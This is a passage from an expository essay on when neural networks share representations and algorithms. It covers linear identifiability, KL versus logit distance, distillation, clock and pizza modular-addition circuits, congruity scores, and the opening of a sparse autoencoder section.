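Most classifiers and language models compute their outputs from the last hidden layer in the same way. The layer's activation pattern on an input $x$, called the embedding $f(x)$, has $M$ coordinates. Each possible output $y$, such as a label or a next token, has its own list of $M$ weights, called the unembedding $g(y)$. The inner product of the two vectors is the score, or logit, of $y$, and the network turns the logits into probabilities:

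$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Suppose two networks of this kind, with embeddings $f$ and $f'$, give every output the same probability on every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under certain conditions there is a single invertible matrix $A$ such that $f(x) = Af'(x)$ for every input $x$. This property is called linear identifiability.

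The two networks' last layers must have the same number of coordinates, although the rest of the architecture may differ. The probabilities must agree exactly, even for outputs that neither network would ever produce. A diversity condition also requires that the first network's embeddings span all $M$ dimensions, and that the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ between its unembeddings and that of some fixed output $y_0$ do too. The condition uses differences because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits for an input equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

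To have $M$ independent differences, a network needs at least $M+1$ possible outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand coordinates, so it has enough outputs. An image classifier with ten labels and hundreds of units in its last layer has too few. For example, suppose a network has two coordinates and only two labels, cat and dog, whose unembeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second coordinate never affects the output. One network could use it for the brightness of the picture and another for the time of day, and the output probabilities would not reveal the difference.

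The proof is short. If we divide the probability of $y_i$ by that of $y_0$, the sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big).$$

The second network has the same probabilities, so its own embedding and unembeddings give the same number. Now choose $M$ outputs whose differences are independent in the first network. Let these differences be the columns of a matrix $L$, and let the second network's differences for the same outputs be the columns of $L'$. The $M$ equations then become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Since $L$ is invertible,

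$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x) = Af'(x).$$

Neither $L$ nor $L'$ depends on $x$, so the same $A$ works for every input. It must be invertible, because otherwise all the first network's embeddings would lie in a smaller subspace.

The unembedding differences change by the inverse transpose of $A$, which cancels the effect of $A$ on the logits. The theorem therefore considers each layer together with the weights applied to it, which is the second of Han's two ways of sorting layers. Because invertible linear maps form a group, these pairs of layers and weights fall into exact equivalence classes, and networks in the same class have the same outputs.

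Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that, without the diversity condition or equal numbers of coordinates, identical outputs determine only the part of the embedding that affects the probabilities. For example, suppose a network's embeddings lie on a curved surface in three dimensions, but its unembeddings all lie in a plane. Another network with only two coordinates can give the same outputs without representing the surface's height above the plane.

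Language models often represent words so that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", and the four words form a parallelogram. Marconato and colleagues show that a parallelogram in one network can be distorted in another with identical outputs. Under suitable conditions, though, certain linear properties hold either in all networks with the same outputs or in none. One such property is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which the network's most likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" is "yes" from those for which it is "no".

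Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close their layers come to a linear match. They trained small networks to pick the bottom patch of an image that belongs with a given top patch. The average canonical correlation between runs rose with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units, which they varied from 64 to 8,192. Across four GPT-2 models, the last layers were more strongly correlated with each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, but the original theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models have different numbers of coordinates.

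### Four labels in the plane

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee a nearly linear relation. They measured nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

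An example with four labels and two coordinates shows how the construction works. Each unembedding has length 10. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding. The second network is a copy of the first that swaps the unembeddings of cat and ship, along with the embeddings of their pictures.

| Label | Direction in the first network | Direction in the second | Probability for a cat picture, first | Probability for a cat picture, second |
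|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 90° | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Ship | 90° | 0° | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Truck | 180° | 180° | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| Dog | 270° | 270° | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |

No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, and cats are opposite trucks in the first network but at right angles to them in the second. Yet the two networks' outputs are almost the same. For a cat picture, only the probabilities of truck and dog differ. Each changes by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but the KL divergence weights each change by that label's probability, which is at most 0.000045. The divergence is therefore about 0.00045 nats, and it is the same for pictures of the other three labels.

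For unembeddings of length $\rho$, the divergence is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}},$$

which falls to about 0.00000004 nats at a length of 20 and approaches zero as $\rho$ grows. The embeddings stay where they are throughout. At exactly zero the theorem would apply, but the two networks never get there.

The swap also changes which concepts have a direction. In the first network, cats are next to dogs and ships are next to trucks, so a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, the two animals are opposite each other and so are the two vehicles, so no straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. Only the first network therefore has an "animal" direction. Both networks have a direction that separates cats and ships from trucks and dogs, so the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5.

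Rearranging more labels can remove even this agreement. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of networks. As they increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the networks' outputs fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if each input has only one correct label, both networks' training losses can come arbitrarily close to zero, so a low loss doesn't determine how the labels are arranged.

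### Moving clusters in trained classifiers

To see whether training produces such rearrangements, Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier from ten random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They gave the last layer two coordinates so that they could plot the embeddings directly. Pictures with the same label formed clusters. Automobiles were next to trucks in all ten networks, and cats were next to dogs. Aeroplanes and birds were neighbours in only five, and in four others the frogs lay between them.

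The likely reason is that the unembeddings of easily confused labels have to stay close together. When a network can't distinguish a cat from a dog in a picture, it must give both labels substantial probability, which is hard if their unembeddings point in opposite directions. The unembeddings of labels that the network rarely confuses can go in several places with little effect on its outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues compared two of the networks in detail. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, thousands of times that of the four-label example. With one correct label per picture, a network's loss is its KL divergence from the labels, so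 these two networks were nearly as far from each other as from the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows only that networks with nearly equal loss can arrange their labels differently, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Two coordinates also leave little room for ten clusters, and a larger layer might not constrain the arrangement in the same way.

### Measures that count unlikely outputs

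KL divergence misses the swap because it gives almost no weight to improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. For a label $y$, its main ingredient is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]},$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log ratio between the probabilities of $y$ and a reference label, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the second network. The distance is the largest of these quantities and some related ones, including versions that exchange the roles of inputs and labels. In the simulation with longer and longer unembeddings, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

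If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of the two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. With two coordinates ($M = 2$), this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25, but the pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers had a distance of about 1.55. With the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model ($M = 768$), $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.00065, so the bound is of little use for large networks unless their outputs are extremely close.

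Even where the guarantee ruled nothing out, networks with closer outputs still tended to have more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with twenty seeds for each of five layer widths from 16 to 256, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had a smaller average distance between their outputs and more similar representations, and the results varied less between pairs. With four classes, the accuracy filter removed only one network, so it can't explain the trend with width.

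A second measure is simpler. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each network's unembeddings so that they add up to zero and then compare the lists of logits, $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2.$$

They proved that the average canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

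$$1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. In the four-label example, two logits differ by 10 for each picture, so $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is 200. Since $\mu$ is 100, the bound is $1 - 200/(2\times 100) = 0$, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5. Guaranteeing a correlation of 0.95 would require $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ to be at most 10. Doubling the length of the unembeddings quadruples both $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ and $\mu$, so the bound stays at zero and never mistakes the swapped networks for a match.

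A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. But the smallest probability in the example is about two in a billion, so the upper limit on $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is roughly 350 million, while its true value is 200.

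### Copying a teacher's outputs and losing its concepts

The choice of measure affects distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic pictures of birds in 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attribute values, such as a crest colour, and these attributes became linearly readable from the teachers' last layer. They then trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs, and others to minimise either the squared or the absolute differences between logits.

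| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes | Average canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give an accuracy of about 0.03, so the first student had lost almost all the linearly readable information about the birds' attributes, even though it classified birds as well as its teacher. However, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it, so some of the gap may reflect how well each kind of training worked, not just which differences each measure ignores.

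Even at a canonical correlation of 0.99, the attributes were not fully preserved. Nielsen and colleagues proved a bound on how much a linearly encoded concept can degrade, but the bound is weaker for concepts whose readout requires large combinations of the unembeddings. Errors too small to affect the average correlation can therefore degrade a concept that depends on directions with little effect on the logits.

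They also acknowledge that logit distance counts differences among outputs to which a network gives almost no probability, and that those differences may be noise. In the four-label example, one network gives a cat picture a higher probability of being a dog than a truck, and the other does the reverse. Logit distance counts this disagreement equally whether it reflects a real difference in how the networks group animals and vehicles or an accident of training that never affects a decision.

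### What the last layer leaves undetermined

Even when two networks give identical outputs, the theorem covers only the last hidden layer, so their earlier layers need not correspond. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. This restriction is serious for research on shared concepts, much of which studies intermediate layers.

The theorem also doesn't single out any direction as a concept, because any exact match between layers pairs up meaningless directions as well as meaningful ones. Finding preferred directions requires a further assumption, such as the one behind sparse dictionaries, that only a few features are active on each input.

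### The same response to further training

Networks with similar outputs now may still behave differently if training continues. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) compared checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) by how they respond to a disturbance. The networks were small transformers learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The disturbance was tripling the weight decay for 200 steps, and Truong measured its effect on test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint.

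Repeating the disturbance with different training batches produced similar responses in the same checkpoint, and differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variance. Truong then calculated fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these descriptors predicted part of the response that loss and the overall size of the weights did not, explaining between 9.5% and 17.5% of the variation in runs left out of the fitting.

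The same descriptors were informative within each run, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Adding them to the matching procedure appeared to reduce the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%. As a control, Truong took the part of the descriptors that loss and weight size could not predict and shuffled it between runs. The improvement was at least as large in 30% of the shuffles. The test could have missed a weak effect, since it reliably detected an artificial signal only when that signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real descriptors. The study also covers only one task and one architecture.

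## Small networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers have worked out, step by step, how small networks solve tasks like the addition problem in Truong's experiment. This lets them compare what two networks compute, which they can't learn from a similarity score between layers. But they still disagree about whether some well-studied networks use one algorithm or two.

### Multiplying with matrices

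Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two elements of a group, $a$ and $b$, and output their product $ab$. For example, the hours on a 12-hour clock form a group in which the product of two hours is their sum, wrapping around after 12, so 10 and 3 give 1. In the group $S_5$, the elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and the product of two reorderings is the result of doing one after the other.

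The proposed algorithm uses a group representation, which assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of a group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. A group representation is a mathematical object that exists whether or not any network has learned it, unlike a network's internal representation, which is an activation pattern that occurs only when the network runs.

The network turns $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, then multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. For each candidate answer $c$, it multiplies this matrix by $\rho(c^{-1})$ and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the character, is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when $c = ab$.

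On the clock, we can assign each hour $h$ a rotation by $30h$ degrees. Rotating by 300 degrees for 10 o'clock and by 90 for 3 o'clock gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. The diagonal entries of a rotation by $\theta$ sum to $2\cos\theta$, so the score of candidate $c$ is $2\cos(30°(a+b-c))$. The correct answer, 1 o'clock, scores 2, its neighbours score 1.73, and 7 o'clock scores −2.

A second group representation, which rotates by 150 degrees per hour, also gives the correct answer a score of 2 but gives the neighbours −1.73. Adding the two sets of scores increases the correct answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.27 to 2, so a network benefits from using several group representations.

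Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has seven. One assigns 1 to everything and is useless here. The sign representation assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation treats the five objects as the corners of a regular four-dimensional figure and assigns each reordering the $4\times4$ matrix that rearranges the corners in the same way.

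Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on $S_5$ in detail. Of its 128 hidden units, 7 were used only for the sign representation, 119 only for the standard representation, and 2 were always off. The characters of these two group representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that encodes the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.8 of random guessing. Removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0009.

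The evidence is strongest for the first and last steps. In the 119 standard units, the matrix $\rho(ab)$ accounts for only 11.3% of the variance in activity, and finding it there doesn't prove that the units computed it by multiplying matrices. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), reports that Stander and colleagues took apart networks trained on permutations in the same way and found a different algorithm, which uses cosets, or equal-sized blocks of elements. For example, sorting the hours by their remainder after division by 3 gives the blocks {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. So researchers can disagree about the algorithm even in a network small enough to take apart completely.

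### A shared family of features

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on $S_5$ with different seeds. Most often, a network used two group representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some networks used more. Three other representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Efficiency alone doesn't explain these results, because the networks used the standard representation more often than a second four-dimensional one that performs better for the same total size of weights.

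Across seven groups, with four seeds each, transformers consistently learned fewer group representations than networks with one hidden layer, although the transformers had more parameters. For addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of features to the random starting weights.

Chughtai and colleagues found evidence against strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits (a circuit is the set of parts that carries out a computation). Their evidence supports weak universality, the claim that such networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The networks share a family of possible features, the irreducible representations of the group, but each network learns only some of them.

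For this family, we can list every candidate feature before examining any network, which was not possible in the comparisons of units and layers. Two features count as the same if they encode the same irreducible representation, up to an invertible linear map. This is an exact equivalence relation, so it needs no threshold. If two networks both have units for the sign representation, then by this definition they share the concept of an even reordering.

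The relation divides features into classes but not whole networks, because sharing a feature is not transitive between networks. Suppose one network uses the sign and standard representations, a second uses the standard and a five-dimensional one, and a third uses both five-dimensional ones. The second shares a feature with each of the others, but the first and third share none. Requiring the same set of group representations does give equivalence classes, but many networks trained on the same task fall into different ones. Requiring only the same algorithm puts all of them in one class.

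### Two ways to add hours

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. The networks usually studied for this task place the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can add numbers on a circle in two ways. In one, the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds the two angles. This is the group representation algorithm applied to addition. It requires multiplication, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. A transformer can multiply by using attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes.

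In the pizza algorithm, the network instead takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

On a 12-hour clock, this gives the following results.

| Hours added | Correct answer | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
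| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | 1 | 195° | 0.26 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 | None | 0 |
| 9 and 3 | 0 | None | 0 |

All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. Doubling the angle does this, since 15 and 195 degrees both become 30. The doubling needs only absolute values, which units that set negative values to zero can easily compute, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling in trained networks by trying every possible input.

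The last two rows show the algorithm's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 8 + 2 from 9 + 3. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one network trained on addition modulo 59, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

The two algorithms predict different logits for a candidate $c$:

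$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Only the pizza algorithm's logits depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. When they kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

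Another measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the logit of the correct answer depends only on the distance between $a$ and $b$, and near 1 if the distance doesn't matter. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When the strength of attention was varied gradually, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some networks in between may have used clock on some circles and pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers used clean circles, and the rest arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

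### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact version, we can find a number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

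A network's circles usually don't correspond to exact remainders, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on a given circle. For example, on a circle that turns three times as fast as the ordinary one, the numbers modulo 7 appear in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. A unit that uses this circle might respond to the answers 5, 3 and 1, while a unit on another circle responds to 2, 3 and 4. Both units respond only when the answer is 3. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a reliable answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In trained networks, the number of circles grew at about that rate.

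They compare this to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza can be different circuits that carry out the same abstract algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the internal states themselves have the same shape. They start from the observation that a first-layer unit's sum, before it sets negative values to zero, is approximately

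$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed phases, or offsets, for that unit. If $\phi = \psi$ in every unit on a circle, the sums depend only on the midpoint, and together they form a disc, the pizza. If the two phases are independent, the sums preserve the positions of both numbers and form a torus, the surface of a ring. In neither case do they form the circle of summed angles that the clock algorithm predicts.

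Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention both had discs. In each, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, even in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of pizza and clock. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, had a torus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also describes independent input phases, the condition for a torus, in two-layer networks.

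This is good evidence that the first layers of the supposed clock and pizza networks are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't establish that they are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested hundreds of trained networks and still found a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of attention, though the difference in phases was small. On one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, the difference was very strong. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also had an extra term that depends on the sum of the two numbers.

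Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the torus and the disc in the same family because a linear projection turns a torus into a disc. But no map can reverse this projection, because it sends both 8 + 2 and 9 + 3, which are separate points on the torus, to the centre of the disc. So "can be projected onto" is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't symmetric.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still treats clock and pizza as different algorithms and shows that a good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other. Averaged over all inputs, each logit formula explains about $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the other's variance. A more sensitive test measures how much the explained variance rises when the pizza formula is added to the clock formula. It rose by 0.19 on artificial pizza logits, but never by more than 0.0012 in networks trained on addition modulo 31. Distance irrelevance in these networks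 was between 0.976 and 0.990. Their logits clearly follow the clock formula.

That result doesn't refute Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because a network with a torus in its first layer can also produce clock logits. The papers use different criteria, so two networks can match by one and not by another. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of outputs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes of layers, and McCracken and colleagues compare abstract plans.

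### Comparing every network that runs an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition of equivalence that doesn't require anyone to write the algorithms down. They call an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail an interpretation, and a network that runs it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same set of implementations. Equality of sets is an equivalence relation, so the exact definition sorts interpretations into classes.

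Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate the equivalence of two networks from samples, using a score called congruity.

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should still implement the same interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure the distance between their hidden layers by how well a linear map can turn one into the other and back.
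3. Count 1 if the first network's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant, and 0 otherwise. Then do the same with the networks' roles reversed.
4. Repeat this for $n$ rounds and add up the counts. If the total is $s$, the congruity is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If both networks have the same interpretation, a network's own variants should be no closer to each other than to the other network's variants. Each comparison is then equally likely to count 0 or 1, so $s/n$ is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If the interpretations are very different, every comparison counts 1, so $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

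Because the formula adds the two directions together, congruity can be a perfect 1 even when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, and the second network's variants surround them at a distance of 1 in many perpendicular directions. The first network's variants are always closer to each other than to the second's. But the second network's variants are 1.41 apart, so they are always closer to the first's than to each other. The counts are therefore 1 and 0 in every round, which gives a congruity of 1. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference between the two sets.

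### Sorting, counting and finding Mary

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task for which they knew the algorithms. A network receives ten numbers and has to decide whether they are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four of these sort the list first. One of the four then checks whether even and odd numbers alternate. Another sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks whether the results are all equal. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count occurs twice.

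They translated each algorithm into the weights of a transformer and then trained 100 variants of each, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. The training forced each variant to keep the original algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

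The second test used GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, and that the Pythia models share a different one. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by altering attention components outside the circuit, then compared the variants on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

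This agrees with the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the first test, because models in the same family also share their training text and most of their design. Either could make their layers similar whatever algorithm they use. In the first test, variants of one algorithm had different architectures, so a shared design can't explain the result as easily.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's states when predicting the next token in ordinary text with its states when identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48, higher than the average congruity between two sorting algorithms. Scores from different experiments therefore aren't comparable, and a fixed cut-off for "the same algorithm" would mean different things in different settings.

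### Is "indistinguishable" transitive?

Sun and Toneva put a 95% confidence interval around each score and mark some pairs of interpretations as statistically indistinguishable. The exact definition is transitive, but statistical indistinguishability, like similarity above a threshold, need not be.

For example, suppose one number summarizes each variant's hidden layer. For three networks A, B and C, the numbers follow bell curves with averages of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Congruity is then 0.84 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.51 between A and C. With 20 rounds, a test would usually distinguish A from C, but not A from B or B from C. With several hundred rounds, it would distinguish all three, so the classes also depend on how much data the researcher collects.

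Sun and Toneva prove that their distance between layers obeys the triangle inequality, but near matches still need not be transitive, as with the earlier distances. They calculated congruity for every pair in the first two experiments, so it would be easy to check whether the pairs they marked as indistinguishable form separate groups.

### One network, two algorithms

A more basic objection is that one network may implement several algorithms. Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

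A network with two hidden units can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 adds the inputs. Unit 2 adds them, subtracts 1 and sets a negative result to zero. The output is unit 1's value minus twice unit 2's.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
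| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On one interpretation, the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. On another, it computes whether at least one input is 1 (the fourth column) and whether both are (unit 2), then subtracts the second from the first. Both interpretations are correct for every input, and they make the same predictions about interventions. If we change "at least one" to 0 while leaving "both" at 1, the second interpretation predicts an output of −1. In the network, this means setting both units to 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1.

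The two interpretations differ in their alignment map, the rule that matches internal states to steps of the algorithm. The first matches each step to one unit, while the second matches "at least one" to a combination of two units. If we allow only single units, the network implements the first interpretation but not the second. Every network that implements one also implements the other if we allow any linear combination, so the ambiguity here is harmless because both interpretations belong to the same equivalence class under Sun and Toneva's definition.

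A network could sort a list in one half and look for duplicates in the other, then average the two answers. It would implement both a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm, although most networks that implement one don't implement the other. Sorting and counting are still different interpretations, but their sets of implementations overlap. Networks therefore don't fall into separate classes by algorithm, because the mixed network shares one algorithm with a pure sorter and another with a pure counter, while the sorter and the counter share none.

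### Maps that do the work themselves

The problem becomes much worse if we allow any alignment map. Suppose a layer only copies two inputs. A sufficiently complicated map could compute from the copies whether at least one input is 1, and we would then credit the network with a step that the map performed. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can align practically any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

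Sun and Toneva prove a similar result for pairs of networks. If two networks give the same outputs and each has at least one part that doesn't affect those outputs, some reversible map turns the states of one into the states of the other while preserving the effects of interventions. The proof uses the fact that one real number can encode several. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which we can recover both. An unused part of one network can therefore store everything that happens in the other. If we allowed such maps, networks with the same outputs would count as having the same algorithm, even if one sorts and the other counts, or one uses the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm.

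Their reply is that a meaningful comparison must limit the permitted maps, and that equivalence is always relative to that limit. They express the trade-off through interpretive compression $\kappa$, the largest distance between any two implementations of an interpretation. The distance between interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ is at most

$$\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

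where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' layers. Allowing more maps adds implementations, which can only increase $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is large, even identical layers don't guarantee similar interpretations.

The reply keeps two networks from counting as equivalent just because their outputs match, but it doesn't determine which limit on interpretations is right. Sun and Toneva measure the distance between layers with linear maps because many researchers think networks encode features as directions. In their experiments, the changes they use to make variants set the limit on interpretations, so a researcher who alters different parts of a network compares it at a different level of detail. Choosing a limit resembles choosing a group when comparing layers, and it affects the dispute over addition in the same way. A torus and a disc match if any linear projection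 is allowed, but not if the map must be invertible.

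## Feature dictionaries learned from one model with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for finding the directions in which a network may encode features. An SAE learns these directions from a layer's activations. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model from different seeds often disagree about a large share of the directions. Because the network is the same, the disagreement comes from the SAEs. Until we know why they disagree, a feature with no counterpart in a second network is weak evidence that the second network lacks the concept.

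### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a layer's activation pattern $h$, a vector with $d$ coordinates, and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into a longer list $z$ of feature activations. The function $\sigma$ makes most of them zero and none of them negative. The decoder, on the right, uses the active features to rebuild the pattern:

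$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$, the $i$th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Researchers call the full set of these directions a dictionary.

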